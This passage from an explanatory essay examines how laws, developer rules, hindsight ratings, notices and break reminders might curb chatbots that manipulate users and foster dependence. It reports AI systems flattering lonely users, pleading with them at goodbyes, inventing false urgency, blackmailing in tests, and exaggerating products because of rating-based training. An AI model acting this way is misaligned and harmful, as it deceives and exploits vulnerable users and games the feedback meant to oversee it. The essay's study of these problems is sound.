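SB 243 also requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. It would do little for Owen, who isn't suicidal and knows his assistant is a program.

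Adam's Law comes much closer to Owen's case, but it covers children and he is sixty-one, so it would protect him only if the company applied the children's rules to everyone instead of checking ages. According to the California State Senate, companies can be liable if they don't take reasonable measures against emotionally manipulative replies that foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family. The law is aimed at claims of special understanding, like the assistant's claim that nobody else knew Owen's heart as it did. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* adds that the chatbot's long-term memory must be off by default, with some exceptions from the age of sixteen, which would make it harder for a chatbot to use what a child confided months ago.

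People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. There seem to be no public cases under it yet. State officials have been more active under other laws. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* reports that 42 attorneys general warned companies that "sycophantic and delusional" replies might break consumer protection and children's privacy laws.

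In November 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its platform and its users' private chats. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale would include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would learn what many of these people fear and whom they trust, which is much of the information needed to manipulate them.

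China's biggest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, responded to the country's measures before they took effect by shutting down the personas that users had built, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Some users lost companions modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its app for chatting with personas. Smaller apps also kept running, so the shutdown may have moved some dependent users to other apps without making them less dependent.

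Article 19 of the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* requires that users have a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert. A regulator could argue that chatbot messages begging users to stay break this rule, though a company might answer that users can always close the app. Companies must also submit safety assessments, but these don't score emotional dependence as a separate category, according to Just Security.

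Regulators can issue warnings, suspend services and impose fines, but it is unclear whether they have punished anyone for fostering dependence. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported action against more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted problems such as false information, impersonation and content harmful to minors, and the report doesn't mention the companion rules.

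No one seems to have published measurements of whether any of these laws has reduced manipulation. Researchers could start by repeating the audit of 1,200 goodbyes in places with different rules.

### Written rules for models

Developers can prohibit manipulation without waiting for a law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, says that Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses to influence people, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also says that companies building on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate their own users, for example with false urgency, so an instruction to sell heart monitors wouldn't excuse what Owen's assistant said. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

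There is some evidence that models can learn such rules. Training on Claude's principles helped make blackmail rarer in tests by Kutasov and colleagues. But flattering a lonely man is less obviously wrong than blackmail. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed its rules in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Those were OpenAI's own automated tests, and they can't measure whether users became less dependent.

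A rule can also be too narrow. If a company forbids appeals to guilt when a user says goodbye, that would stop "Please don't leave, I need you!" but not "one more thing", which worked better. A better rule would require the system to just say goodbye back, unless the person is in danger. Companies could probably follow this rule without losing much, since one of the six apps in the audit never used a manipulative farewell.

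### Asking for ratings later

Rules have less effect if training rewards a model for breaking them. One remedy is to ask people to rate a reply after they have seen its consequences. In the earlier example with invented ratings, susceptible users gave manipulative replies 0.9 and honest ones 0.7. Suppose the company asks again a month later, and those who regret following the manipulative advice give it 0.3. If half of them regret it, the average for manipulative replies falls to 0.6, below the 0.7 for honest ones. The incentive to manipulate these users disappears once more than a third of them regret following the advice.

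Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a similar idea in *RLHS* (2025), using assistants that advised shoppers. Training on ratings collected straight after a conversation encouraged an assistant to make products sound better than they were. Another assistant was trained on ratings from simulated shoppers who first saw how the purchase would turn out. Real people who tried the assistants got more useful help from the one trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with it.

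Hindsight ratings work well when a television lacks a promised feature, because the buyer finds out. They work less well if the manipulation succeeds completely, because people who have adopted false beliefs may keep rating the conversation highly, as some of Claude's users did. Owen, for example, might still be grateful for his heart monitor after a year. Companies would therefore also need raters who can check the facts and have no relationship with the assistant.

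### Notices, breaks and second opinions

Telling people they are talking to a machine prevents one kind of deception, but it doesn't seem to make them much harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some that an AI had written the arguments, some that a human expert had, and others nothing. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the arguments were about equally persuasive in all three groups. A notice is even less likely to help someone like Ruth, who has known from the start that her companion is a program.

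A break reminder after two or three hours would miss most regular users in the MIT Media Lab's survey, who ended their sessions within an hour. There is little direct evidence about the people it would reach. In a 2015 study of an online slot machine, Auer and Griffiths studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Fewer than 1% of sessions ended when players saw a plain version, and about 1.4% ended when they saw a more detailed one. Gamblers may respond differently from chatbot users, but this suggests that a reminder alone won't do much. A time limit like the one in Adam's Law is stronger, though it can't stop a chatbot from giving bad advice before the limit is reached.

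Teaching people to recognise manipulation has had modest results. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about tricks such as emotionally loaded language, and the viewers then recognised the tricks about 5 percentage points more often. Recognising a trick in a quiz is easier than noticing it in a conversation with a trusted assistant, and most people in the *AI Watchdog* experiment didn't report the tricks even after learning about them beforehand.

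Keeping other sources of advice is probably the best protection, although it doesn't seem to have been tested with chatbots. Courts already value independent advice, which is the usual defence against a claim of undue influence. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s provide indirect support. He asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. When one other person in the room answered correctly, people went along with the group only about a quarter as often. For Owen, that person could be a pharmacist who says the monitor isn't worth buying. Keeping other sources is hardest for the people who need them most, who often depend on a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask.

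### Would strict rules make chatbots cold?

*California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that Adam's Law is too vague about what counts as excessive praise or special understanding. FIRE also says the same limits would be plainly unacceptable for books or films. A company that can't tell what the law allows may make its chatbot less kind to be safe. Similarly, a rule against frightening people could discourage an assistant from telling Owen that his chest pain might be heart disease.

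There is some evidence for this worry. The DeepMind researchers suspected that safety training had made Gemini stilted on medical subjects, and China's rules led companies to remove popular personas. But making models warmer can also cause problems. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also agreed more with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad.

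The best reply to the objection is that a rule can forbid manipulation without forbidding warmth or fear. The European Commission accepts that honest persuasion can appeal to emotions, provided the information is accurate and people remain free to decide. An assistant can tell Owen to call a doctor immediately, and say it is sorry he is frightened, without inventing a midnight deadline. American courts give misleading advertising much less protection than other speech, so a ban on false deadlines should be easier to defend than one on excessive praise.

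This reply works less well for flattery and dependence, where companies have to judge what is excessive for a particular person. FIRE's complaint is strongest there. Lawmakers could start with conduct that is easier to identify, such as false deadlines, pleading at goodbyes and telling users to keep secrets from their families. Ruth's companion could still say it enjoyed the evening, as long as it didn't then plead with her to stay.
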